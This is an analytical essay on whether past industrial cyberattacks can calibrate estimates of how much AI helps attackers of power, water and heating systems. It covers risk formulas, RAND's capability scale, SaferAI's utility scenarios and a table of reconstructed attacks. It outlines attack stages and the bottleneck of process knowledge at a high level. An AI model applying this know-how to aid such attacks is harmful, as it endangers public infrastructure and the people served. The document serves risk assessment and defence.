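# Can past industrial cyberattacks calibrate estimates of AI uplift to infrastructure attackers?

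## What is being estimated, and why past attacks are used

Power grids, water works and factories depend on small computers that open valves, start pumps and trip breakers. A cyber-physical attack is an intrusion that changes or stops such a physical process, or is designed to. These attacks have traditionally required both hacking skill and engineering knowledge, and AI models that write code and explain technical manuals may now supply some of each. AI uplift is the difference in cost, required skill, time, success rate or reach between an attacker with AI and the same attacker without it.

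The last clause of that definition, the comparison with what the attacker could have done without AI, is the hardest part to estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* describes an intruder who used Claude and GPT models against a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico, and who found a possible route to its control systems but did not get in. If the AI helped, the amount of uplift depends on what the same intruder would have done with a search engine and vendor manuals instead. They might have found the route a month later, or might never have noticed that there were control systems to attack. The second case implies far more uplift than the first, and nobody can rerun the intrusion to learn which is right.

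People who work in the field describe the change mostly in words. Diana Kelley of the security firm Noma Security told Axios that AI lowers the "time, cost, and expertise needed" to exploit existing weaknesses (Sabin 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). In the same article, Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, another security firm, said that attackers previously might have had to obtain the devices themselves or study technical manuals first. Neither gives a number. Analysts who want one use attacks that investigators have publicly reconstructed. The main cases are Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, the Havex malware of 2014, the attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, the 2017 attack on safety controllers at a Saudi oil and gas plant, and FrostyGoop in 2024.

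### From the network to the machine

A utility uses two kinds of computer systems. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. NIST, the US standards agency, defines operational technology (OT) as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. An industrial control system (ICS) is the part of OT that runs a physical process such as water treatment.

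*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) describes the parts of an industrial control system. Sensors take measurements, such as the pressure in a pipe. A programmable logic controller (PLC), which is a small industrial computer, receives these readings, applies rules programmed by engineers, and sends commands to actuators, such as pumps. If the pressure in a pipeline falls too low, the PLC makes the pumps push harder. Human operators monitor the process on screens and can change the PLC's instructions from the same screens.

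According to a market report that Cary and Cebul cite, ten companies held 67 percent of the global factory automation market in 2019, so an attacker who has learned one vendor's equipment will encounter it again elsewhere. But floor layouts, local rules and the mix of machinery vary, so even two factories that make the same product can have very different control systems, and an attacker can apply only part of what they learned at one plant to another.

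An attack therefore has two stages. In the first, the intruder breaks into the IT network by ordinary means and moves from there into the industrial system. In the second, they use what they have collected to develop and carry out the attack on the process. If a controller is connected directly to the internet, the intruder can skip most of the first stage. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) divides the work more finely, into access, discovery, control, damage and cleanup, where cleanup means convincing the operators of a false account of what happened. According to the paper, discovery and control can take months or years after the first access, before anyone sees damage.

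Attackers spend most of that time building process knowledge, an understanding of which changes to the plant cause harm and which ones the plant tolerates or its operators correct. To burst a pipeline, in Cary and Cebul's example, an attacker has to know how much pressure the pipe can take, where that section sits on the network, which pumps serve it, how to address those pumps, and what safety features stand in the way. Some of those features are beyond the attacker's reach. For example, a mechanical relief valve with no network connection will open regardless of the controller's commands. An attacker who only wants to wipe software or lock it for ransom may need nothing beyond network access.

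So "they got into the controller" can describe very different events. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on PLC security, grades the potential damage of an attack in three steps:

- limited, if the attacker only gathers information or gains access;
- substantial, if the attack can stop the process partly or completely;
- severe, if the attacker can covertly control the process.

Even the top grade describes only control over the process. An attacker with that control still needs process knowledge to break a machine.

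The events of summer 2026 show how wide the gap can be. TechRadar's *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* reports that in July attackers reached industrial controllers at water systems in at least 12 US states, and that more than 30 systems in Minnesota lost control of equipment within two days. The physical effects were small. Sabin reports changed water pressure in some towns and precautionary advice to boil water. Many facilities switched to manual operation and kept running, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies study relayed by the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới in *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ*. On the three-step scale, this is substantial damage at many sites, with no public sign of lasting destruction at any of them.

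Attackers can also use access to prepare for a later attack. In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs. The attackers were reading from the controllers to understand their targets ahead of later disruption, according to the agencies' warning as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*. Estimates of how common infrastructure attacks are and how much they cost will differ widely depending on whether they count every such intrusion or only physical effects.

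### Uplift, baseline, calibration and reference class

Uplift can take several forms. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes capability uplift, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The Google DeepMind team measures the time, effort and knowledge an attack requires, and the attacker's ability to scale it up. To take invented numbers, if an attack takes a team twelve months without AI and four months with it, the uplift in time is eight months, or a factor of three.

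The twelve months in that example are the baseline, the estimated cost, skill, time, success or reach when attackers have no useful AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents risk models for the non-profit SaferAI that start from such a baseline, defines it as a world where attackers have no AI or get negligible benefit from it. Even at baseline, the skill, time and money needed can be very low. TechRadar notes that between November 2023 and January 2024, attackers compromised at least 75 Unitronics controllers by exploiting default or missing passwords, which requires no AI.

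An error in the baseline causes a proportional error in the uplift estimate. If the team in the example would really have needed only six months without AI, the factor drops from three to one and a half, even though the AI is the same.

Calibration means setting or checking an estimate's numbers against observed cases. Suppose an expert guesses that an attack on a substation takes two years to prepare, then finds that comparable attackers needed nine months (both figures are invented). The expert should then shorten the guess.

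The reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to the one in question. For a small American water works, it could be the Unitronics intrusions or every known attack that damaged equipment, including Stuxnet. The first choice sets a baseline of almost no attacker capability, while the second sets one that only a state could meet, even though the Unitronics intrusions and Stuxnet were both attacks on PLCs. The analyst has to judge which kind of attack they fear before any data can help.

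### RAND's scale of operations

Analysts also need a common unit for "how much attacker" a case involved. Many use a scale that Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND (2024), the US research organisation, published in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It sorts cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions unchanged. Each level covers operations roughly as capable as, or less capable than, the following:

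| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; well-resourced terrorist organisations; insiders |
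| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

The definitions cover more than people, time and money. An OC1 attacker has no existing infrastructure, while an OC4 attacker has vast infrastructure plus the legal cover and communications intercepts that a state can provide. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and insiders who have far less money and skill but already have access.

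The budget ceiling rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. An analyst who places a past attack one level too high therefore overstates its budget ceiling by a factor of ten or a hundred.

RAND cautions that its scale combines funding, skill, staff and prior access into one dimension, and that the levels are points on a continuum. The scale also rates operations, so a single state can run some at OC4 and a few at OC5. Murray and colleagues adapt it to rate actors and assign infrastructure sabotage to OC4.

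The scale is also harder to apply to industrial targets because RAND designed it to describe people who steal AI models. The professions it lists for the upper levels are cybersecurity, human intelligence gathering and physical operations. The list is open-ended, but it doesn't mention process engineering. Two teams of ten with the same budget both count as OC3 even if only one includes somebody who knows how a water plant fails, which may be the most important difference between them in a cyber-physical attack.

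### Who needs the estimate

AI developers need estimates of uplift to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as if-then rules, in which a company applies certain protections once a model passes a certain score on a test of hacking ability. They object that these rules never measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the protections reduce it or whether they are enough. To turn a test score into a statement about harm, a developer has to know what attackers could already do without the model.

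*What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water* (Jones, 2026) reports that the water attacks have led to calls for governments to adopt minimum security standards, more funding and intelligence sharing. Standards are hard to impose. During the Biden administration, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic measures from water utilities but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups, according to Sabin. Murray and colleagues also hope that regulators will eventually set limits on AI in terms of expected harm, which would make the baseline part of the rule.

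The utilities have the least room to act on any estimate. John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, said in SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* that the typical small utility has one IT person for everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. He has a business interest in raising alarm, but the staffing problem is easy to believe. A utility like that can make perhaps one improvement this year and has to choose it well.

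These decisions depend on what makes an attack easy. If it is mostly default passwords and controllers exposed to the open internet, limiting an AI model removes little risk, and the money should go to passwords and firewalls. If the model does the work of an engineer the attacker could never have hired, limiting it removes much more risk. The same attack on a water system can seem to fit either case, depending on the baseline used.

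### Three uses for the record of past attacks

The most ambitious use of the record is to take team sizes, durations and success rates from the known cases and use them as the baseline. This works only if the cases resemble the attacks that people with AI would attempt, someone has worked out what they cost, and the attacks that became public don't differ much from those that stayed hidden. There is reason to doubt the last condition, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The cost of an attack also depends on what is counted. A state that already owns the tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than it paid to build the whole capability, so a single case can yield two correct cost figures that are far apart.

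A more modest use of past attacks is to set an upper bound on the minimum cost of an attack. If a small team once spent a certain sum to stop a process at a certain kind of plant, the cheapest way to do it under the conditions of that time cost no more than that sum. One good case is enough to establish this, however unrepresentative the other cases are. The record doesn't provide a lower bound in the same way, because a lack of cheap attacks may mean that they were impossible, but it may equally mean that nobody capable wanted to carry one out, or that nobody noticed when they did.

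The record can also show which steps are hard, even without estimates of what they cost. Rodriguez and colleagues use attack histories this way for cyberattacks in general. They break representative attacks into stages, identify those where attackers have struggled, and focus their tests of AI models there, because they reason that AI changes the danger most where it makes a formerly expensive stage cheap. For industrial targets, the obvious candidate is process knowledge. If attackers in the known cases reached the controllers and then stalled because they did not understand the plant, testing whether a model can explain the plant would reveal more about uplift than another test of whether it can break into an office network. This use requires only a correct ranking of the steps by difficulty, which is easier to get than correct dollar figures. But the ranking reflects what human attackers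 found hard, and a step that took them months of reading manuals may be among the easier ones for a language model.

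## How a baseline enters an estimate of AI uplift

Nobody can say with confidence how much damage attacks on power companies will do next year. Analysts therefore estimate the parts of that number separately, since somebody may know how many groups attempt such attacks, or what a day without power costs a county. For cyberattacks, the usual breakdown has four factors:

> annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

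The result is an expected value, an average over good and bad years. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) borrows the approach from other high-risk industries, where analysts ask how often a chain of events starts, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm follows if it does. To estimate AI uplift, an analyst fills in the factors twice, once for the baseline and once for attackers with AI.

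An attack usually has several steps, and the attacker has to get through all of them, so the probability of success is itself a product:

> probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later p is the chance of completing that step given that the earlier ones worked. Attackers who get past the first defences tend to be better than average or to face a weaker victim, so multiplying the average success rates of the steps would usually give too low a figure.

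SaferAI's baseline for ransomware against small and medium-sized companies shows how the parts combine. Murray and colleagues assume ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of roughly $102 million a year. The overall chance of success is low because an attempt must get through every step, and the chances for individual steps range from 50 percent for getting malicious code to execute to about 90 percent for collecting the victim's files.

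Even the number of groups rests on a chain of assumptions. The team starts with about 700 criminal affiliates that rent ransomware from larger operators and supposes that about 200 of them are groups of around ten people. They then guess that 40 percent of those groups target companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to forty.

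The team can check this result against total ransom payments. If every affiliate earned as much per person as these groups do in the model, total ransom income would be about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. An estimate for sabotage of power grids can't be checked this way, because sabotage produces no payments to add up.

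### The same help can look large or small

Suppose an attack has seven steps and the attacker has a 50 percent chance of completing each one (the numbers in this example and the next are invented). The chance of completing all seven is 0.5^7, or about 0.8 percent. If an AI model raises the chance to 80 percent at three of the steps and leaves the other four unchanged, each improved step multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.6. Together, the three multiply it by about 4, to 3.2 percent. An attack would still fail about 97 percent of the time, but a defender who faces many attempts would see about four times as many succeed.

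The gain from AI depends heavily on how hard the improved steps were without it. If a step succeeds with probability p at baseline, AI can multiply that probability by at most 1/p. Raising a step's success rate from 90 to 100 percent increases the overall chance of success by a ninth, while raising it from 10 to 90 percent multiplies the overall chance by nine. An analyst who mistakes an easy step for a hard one will therefore greatly overestimate the uplift from an AI model that is good at that step.

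Time behaves differently, because the durations of successive steps add up instead of multiplying. Suppose an operation takes ten months, and AI does three months of that work ten times faster. Those three months shrink to about nine days, but the other seven months remain, so the operation takes 7.3 months and is only about 1.4 times faster. Even if the AI did its share instantly, the operation would still take seven months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If the AI could instead do eight of the ten months' work ten times faster, the operation would take 2.8 months, making it about 3.6 times faster. Knowing only how long a past attack took is therefore of limited use, because the analyst also needs to know what the attackers spent the time on.

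Both examples could describe the same AI model helping with the same attack, with a fourfold uplift in success and a 1.4-fold uplift in speed. Analysts differ over which quantity to track. Rodriguez and colleagues count a step as a bottleneck if it takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources, and measure how much AI cuts the cost of that step, as Murray and colleagues explain in their method paper. SaferAI puts more weight on the likelihood that each step succeeds, which the team thinks may carry over better to other kinds of risk. To use past industrial attacks as a baseline, analysts need to know what the attackers spent on each step for the first approach, and how often each step fails for the second.

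### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

Murray and colleagues divide uplift into three kinds. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the probability at baseline, so the seven-step attack above has an efficacy uplift of about 4.

Volume uplift is the number of attempted attacks with AI divided by the number without it. The number of attempted attacks is the number of actors times the attempts per actor. If AI doubled the number of actors and let each make 1.5 times as many attempts, the volume uplift would be 3. With an efficacy uplift of 4, there would be 12 times as many successful attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uplift, both of which can raise volume. Capability uplift adds actors, and throughput uplift adds attempts.

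Target uplift is the ability to attack larger, richer or better-defended victims. If a criminal gang could previously shut down only a small waterworks but can shut down a regional power company with AI, it has gained target uplift even if it attacks no more often. The SaferAI team has no simple equation for this. They model the same kind of attack against a small and a large victim, and look for signs that attackers are moving towards large victims.

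### When a wrong baseline cancels out

How much a wrong baseline distorts an uplift estimate depends on how the analyst got the figure for attackers with AI. If that figure comes from observation, the whole baseline error carries into the ratio, as it did for the team that supposedly needed twelve months without AI. In many estimates, the analyst instead asks an expert how many times more likely or more frequent something becomes with AI, and multiplies the baseline by the answer. Both figures then contain the baseline error, so it cancels out of the ratio.

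An error in the baseline carries over to the estimate of added risk, even when the uplift factor is right. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if language models gained certain capabilities, which is a fivefold uplift. Suppose the experts were right about the factor of five but set the baseline ten times too high. The true figures would then be 0.03 and 0.15 percent, and the added risk would be 0.12 percentage points instead of 1.2. A government needs the added risk to decide how much to spend on prevention, and its estimate would be ten times too high.

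A high baseline probability limits how large the ratio can be. If an expert believes that skilled attackers get into a utility's office network 30 percent of the time, and that AI would triple this, the new figure is 90 percent. If the true baseline is 60 percent, tripling is impossible, and AI can multiply success by at most about 1.7 (these figures are also invented). Experts are most likely to make this mistake about badly defended utilities. If attackers already get in almost every time, AI can barely raise their success rate, though it can still increase the number of attackers or make each attack faster.

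A baseline of zero is worse, because multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. This happens when no attacker of a certain kind has ever attempted a certain attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. To model this, someone has to choose an absolute number of AI-assisted attackers with no past rate to start from, which the team regards as a different problem from estimating a change in an existing rate. They consider entirely new types of attack made possible by AI to be outside their method.

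This problem is central for infrastructure, where nobody has yet carried out some of the most feared attacks. An analyst can avoid it by modelling only attackers with a track record, but the estimate then covers only those attackers.

### SaferAI's attacks on two electric utilities

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber capabilities might lead to harm. The SaferAI study of December 2025 is one that does, and it includes infrastructure.

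The team combined types of attacker, target and method, then worked with four cybersecurity experts to narrow the combinations to nine scenarios. The scenarios range from an OC1 amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to an OC5 state unit that steals weapons designs. In two of them, attackers at OC4, the level of leading state-sponsored groups, move from a utility's office network into its control systems and cut off electricity. One utility is small and the other is large. RAND also grades defences from SL1 to SL5, and the team places both utilities on that scale.

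| | Small utility | Large utility |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Regional US distribution company | Major US company serving several states |
| Customers | About 500,000 | 7 to 9 million |
| Power lines | 25,000 km | More than 230,000 km |
| Annual revenue | $1–2 billion | $20–25 billion |
| Defences | About SL3 or just below | Upper SL3 to lower SL4 |
| Customers who lose power | Tens of thousands | About 1 million |

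Each scenario combines several real cases. The first break-in is based on a flaw in network equipment that became public in 2025, with the 2021 intrusion at Colonial Pipeline as a precedent for entry through remote access. The move from the office network to the control network comes from the Dragonfly 2.0 campaign of 2017, and the sabotage tool from Industroyer2, found in Ukraine in 2022. Each case is evidence that one part of the chain is possible, but none shows how often a single attacker would get through the whole chain, which is the number required for the formula.

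Two of the team's rules for choosing scenarios also affect how far the results can be trusted. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, so the later finding that AI helps in most scenarios partly reflects that selection. They also dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, which they say amateurs generally can't do. This avoids a baseline close to zero, but it excludes amateurs who use an AI model to attack a small water works. The claim about amateurs is also doubtful, since an amateur could have carried out the Unitronics intrusions, whoever was actually behind them.

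The team based its baseline values on published rates where they existed and otherwise generalised from individual cases. Information on failed attacks was especially scarce. One outside expert reviewed each model, and the team usually accepted the reviewers' proposed changes. The team acknowledges that reviewers given finished numbers may adjust them too little.

The study takes the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what intruders do. The catalogue has fourteen categories, from reconnaissance to impact, and the team included those whose failure would stop the attack. Each included step either succeeds or fails. None of the fourteen categories deals specifically with the physical plant, so an expert who estimates the "impact" step for a power company has to cover everything from sending a command to a breaker to knowing whether the grid will absorb the loss.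 Knowledge of the physical process may be the hardest part of an industrial attack, but it has no factor of its own, so the model can't show what would happen if AI supplied it.

### Two benchmarks and a panel of simulated experts

The team then looked at about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks to link an AI model's ability to the factors in the formula. They chose two, neither of which tests work on industrial equipment. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, in areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws, mostly in ordinary software such as web tools and machine-learning libraries.

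For each factor, experts estimated the value it would take if an AI model could solve a given task and every easier one. The study reports two levels of ability. The "state of the art" level, as of October 2025, corresponds to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55 percent of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran, and to an OpenAI coding agent that solved 12.5 percent of BountyBench. The "saturated" level corresponds to a hypothetical model that can reliably do everything in both benchmarks.

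Translating a score into a single hardest task is awkward, because models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The OpenAI agent solved five BountyBench tasks in which it had to find the flaw by itself. These ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in the team's list of 47 tasks, ordered from easiest to hardest. The team added these ranks to get 113, then added up the ranks from the easiest task onwards for as long as the total stayed within 113, which gave fourteen tasks. The study therefore treats the agent as if it could solve exactly the fourteen easiest tasks, even though it had solved number 41. The team calls the procedure imperfect.

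Human experts supplied estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. The team approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, a high and a low value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and made the estimates again. This process takes weeks or months, which probably explains why the team did not repeat it for the other eight scenarios.

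For the other scenarios, including both utilities, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The main argument for such panels is their low cost. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models have been trained on a great deal of technical literature and threat reporting, have shown some calibration on forecasting questions, and are cheap enough to produce thousands of estimates as threats change.

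Both panels estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', within 6 percent on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated experts often gave lower figures, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps compound when the factors are multiplied, and the human panel's estimate of the rise in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated panel's. A tenfold disagreement means that at least one estimate is badly wrong, though agreement would not prove either right.

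The simulated panel on power grids has other weaknesses. Its five members are a network defender, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance specialist. None is a control engineer, and no human panel estimated the utility scenarios for comparison. The language model was also probably trained on many of the public reports the team used to build the baseline. If those reports misrepresent industrial attacks, the panel's answers are likely to do the same, so they are a poor independent check on the reports.

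### What the study found for the utilities

AI at the 2025 level raised expected harm above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, including both attacks on utilities. In those two, the probability of success rose, and it rose further at the saturated level. The study gives the sizes of these increases only in charts.

For the large utility, the simulated experts' reasoning suggests a threshold in AI capability. They repeatedly answered that AI at the 2025 level could not yet give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits. They also reasoned that a model able to solve everything in the benchmarks could probably produce working exploits against real systems. If they are right, uplift for this kind of attack would stay modest for a while and then rise quickly, and a developer who extrapolated from the early figures would underestimate later uplift.

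The evidence on target uplift is mixed. As AI improved, the number of attackers targeting large utilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, as expected under target uplift. But successful attacks per year rose less for large utilities than for small ones, apparently because the extra attackers had less success against better defences. The team concludes that the question needs more direct modelling.

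The rise in the number of attackers is somewhat doubtful, because a lack of skill may not be what holds attackers back at the OC4 level. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, another GovAI report, examines grid attacks that would cause $100 billion of damage. It concludes that lower barriers for the most capable states would have an unclear effect on risk, because those states may already have the capacity and the prospect of retaliation seems to restrain them outside active conflict. SaferAI's scenarios involve much smaller attacks, so the fear of retaliation is presumably weaker, though even these attackers plan to limit the damage to avoid provoking a full response. AI that makes an attack easier does not reduce the risk of retaliation. An estimate in which the number of attackers rises with benchmark scores therefore needs an explanation of why more states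 would choose to attack.

The same caution applies to espionage and ransomware against large companies, the two scenarios in which AI at the 2025 level appeared to reduce risk. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow or mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Where the baseline had a long tail of very high values, cutting off the tail lowered the average even if the best guess hardly moved. The method can therefore produce a fall in risk from the shape of the estimates alone. The same panel also supplied the numbers for the utilities.

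The study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and it does not model how defenders would respond. Both assumptions should make the uplift look larger, while a panel that gives low figures for quantities makes it look smaller, and nobody can tell which effect is stronger.

The 2025 level is also out of date. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of Cybench in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half later that year. The team suspected that their BountyBench level was too low even when they set it, because the public leaderboard did not include newer models. Developers have since released much stronger models, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the saturated level is probably the better guide for an attacker with full access to the best models of 2026. The study has no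 level above that, so its uplift estimate stops rising once a model solves every task, even if later models are more capable.

Better scores on the same two benchmarks would not be enough to establish how much AI helps attackers. In the discussion under SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one commenter doubted that benchmark results are very informative about the potential impact of Mythos Preview. The team agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach. It had heard experts object that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were supposed to estimate from it. The team is now working on adding richer evidence, including results from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to carry out a multi-step attack.

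### Why publish numbers that nobody should use

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and describe them as illustrative and not a forecast. The wide ranges support this caution. For the ransomware scenario with 2025-level AI, the simulated experts' estimates of annual harm run from about $9 million at the 5th percentile to about $1.7 billion at the 95th, nearly two hundred times as much. Ransomware is a common crime on which security companies publish statistics every quarter, while the utility scenarios are based on only a handful of cases.

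The team published the numbers anyway because readers can dispute a specific number. Two experts may both agree that AI "significantly" increases the danger to power grids while one has a 20 percent rise in mind and the other a tenfold one. Splitting the estimate into factors shows them whether they disagree about the number of attackers, a particular step, or the damage. Nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment over decades, and the team hopes AI risk management will do the same. This is a good argument for publishing the factors but a weaker one for publishing a total, which readers may quote without the warning.

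In the method paper, Murray and colleagues add that numerical estimates can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and annual losses stay flat, the modelers know they have to revise it. This test could work within a year or two for ransomware, but it would be slow for attacks on utilities. Suppose that one attack every twenty years would cause a serious blackout without AI, and that AI raises the rate tenfold, to one every two years (both figures are invented). The chance of seeing no such attack in the first two years would still be more than one in three.

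## What the reconstructed attacks show about cost, skill and time

The table below covers the best-documented past attacks that could supply a baseline, along with two sabotage tools, Industroyer2 and PIPEDREAM, that defenders found before they had caused any known damage. The Polish attacks of December 2025 have three rows because the time the attackers are known to have spent at each of the three kinds of site differed so much.

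Each figure has one of three grades. "Observed" means investigators found it in logs, recovered programs or damaged equipment, or heard it from people at the site. "Inferred" means they reasoned from such evidence to something they could not see, such as the date of a break-in whose logs are gone. "Guessed" means an expert judged it to be so and nobody has been able to check.

| Attack | First access to effect | Published estimate of effort | Specialist knowledge | Physical result |
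|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, found 2010 | 5 to 7 months for the 2009 version, if it caused the breakages (inferred) | 5 to 10 core developers for six months (guessed) | Layout and physics of one enrichment plant | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced (inferred) |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Six months or more (inferred) | None | The operators' own software | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours (observed) |
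| Ukraine, December 2016 | Start uncertain | None | Grid communication protocols; devices at the target | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour (observed) |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Almost a year to reach the safety system (inferred) | None | One make of safety controller | Automatic shutdown, no lasting damage (observed) |
| Industroyer2, Ukraine, April 2022 | At least five weeks to the planned date (inferred) | Program dated 16 days before planned use (observed) | Grid communication protocols; devices at the target | No confirmed outage |
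| PIPEDREAM, found April 2022 | No known use | A state's resources, no numbers (inferred) | Controllers from several manufacturers | None known |
| Ukraine, October 2022 | About four months or more (inferred) | About two months to prepare the final attack (inferred) | The operator's own software | Power cut of unpublished length (observed) |
| FrostyGoop, Ukraine, January 2024 | About nine months (inferred) | None | A common industrial protocol; heating controllers | Over 600 apartment buildings without heating for almost two days (observed) |
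| Poland, wind and solar farms, 2025 | At least three weeks (observed) | None | Several makes of grid equipment | At least 30 sites lost remote control but kept generating (observed) |
| Poland, large heat and power plant, 2025 | 7 to 10 months, if one intruder did it all (inferred) | None | Mainly office-network skills | None; security software blocked the attack (observed) |
| Poland, smaller heat and power plant, 2025 | 11 days from the first known scan (observed) | None | How to stop and lock controllers | Turbine and water treatment stopped briefly (observed) |

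Only the Stuxnet row gives a headcount, and that number is a guess. No row gives a budget, because the technical investigations did not produce one.

### How long the attackers were inside

In December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They got into the office networks through malicious email attachments, then stole passwords and worked their way to the control rooms. They opened the breakers mostly through the operators' own software. According to a joint analysis by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's centre for sharing threat information, they had been inside for at least six months. The industrial security firm Dragos reports that the attackers behind the FrostyGoop malware entered the network of a heating company in Lviv in April 2023 and disrupted the heating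 about nine months later, in January 2024.

In past operations, attackers stayed on target for as long as seven months. Cary and Cebul write that the operations "required" this, but the evidence doesn't show that the attackers needed that long. In October 2022, attackers used a Ukrainian utility's own control software to cut power at its substations. The security firm Mandiant, which investigated, found that they had broken in by June and might have had access to the control system for up to three months. It also found signs that the attack was ready as much as three weeks before they launched it. The outage coincided with a wave of Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure. If the attackers were waiting for the missiles, those three weeks don't reflect how hard the attack was.

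The Polish case shows how much elapsed times can vary within one campaign. On 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes the attacks on the farms and on the larger plant, which supplies heat to almost half a million customers.

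The first traces of an intruder at that plant date from between March and May. The intruder was particularly interested in machines whose names marked them as part of the control system, and in the second half of July copied the database that holds the organisation's user accounts. Late in the year, an intruder gathered more passwords and then tried to wipe the plant's computers. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attacker was responsible for both periods. If it was, the operation lasted seven to ten months, with a long quiet stretch in the middle. Otherwise, the seven to ten months in the table cover two separate operations, and the final attack took much less time. The amount of labour is hard to estimate even for the busy periods. In the first one, the intruder's activity was spread out and mostly in office hours, which could mean a cautious full-time team or one person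 with other work to do.

The smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people, appears only in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), because the investigation took more than three months. The attackers entered through a private mobile network that the local grid operator uses to reach remote equipment. They repeatedly logged in to a wind farm's router during December and used it to scan the private network from 18 December, according to Help Net Security's *Previously unseen entry vector used to breach Polish energy plant* (2026). Security Affairs' *Hackers Cross From IT to OT Through a Private APN in Poland* reports that they spent roughly a week on reconnaissance inside the plant. They then used the controllers' own functions to stop the controllers and lock the operators out.

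The shortest interval in the table is the eleven days from first scan to stopped turbine, but the attack may have taken longer. The attackers worked from a small controller at the plant, which investigators later found damaged. A laboratory could recover no data from it, so any earlier visit recorded only on that device is lost. The three weeks for the farms are also a minimum. That period starts on 8 December, when the attackers made changes to an operator's computer, but they also reset the firewalls at every farm, which destroyed most of the record of how and when they got in.

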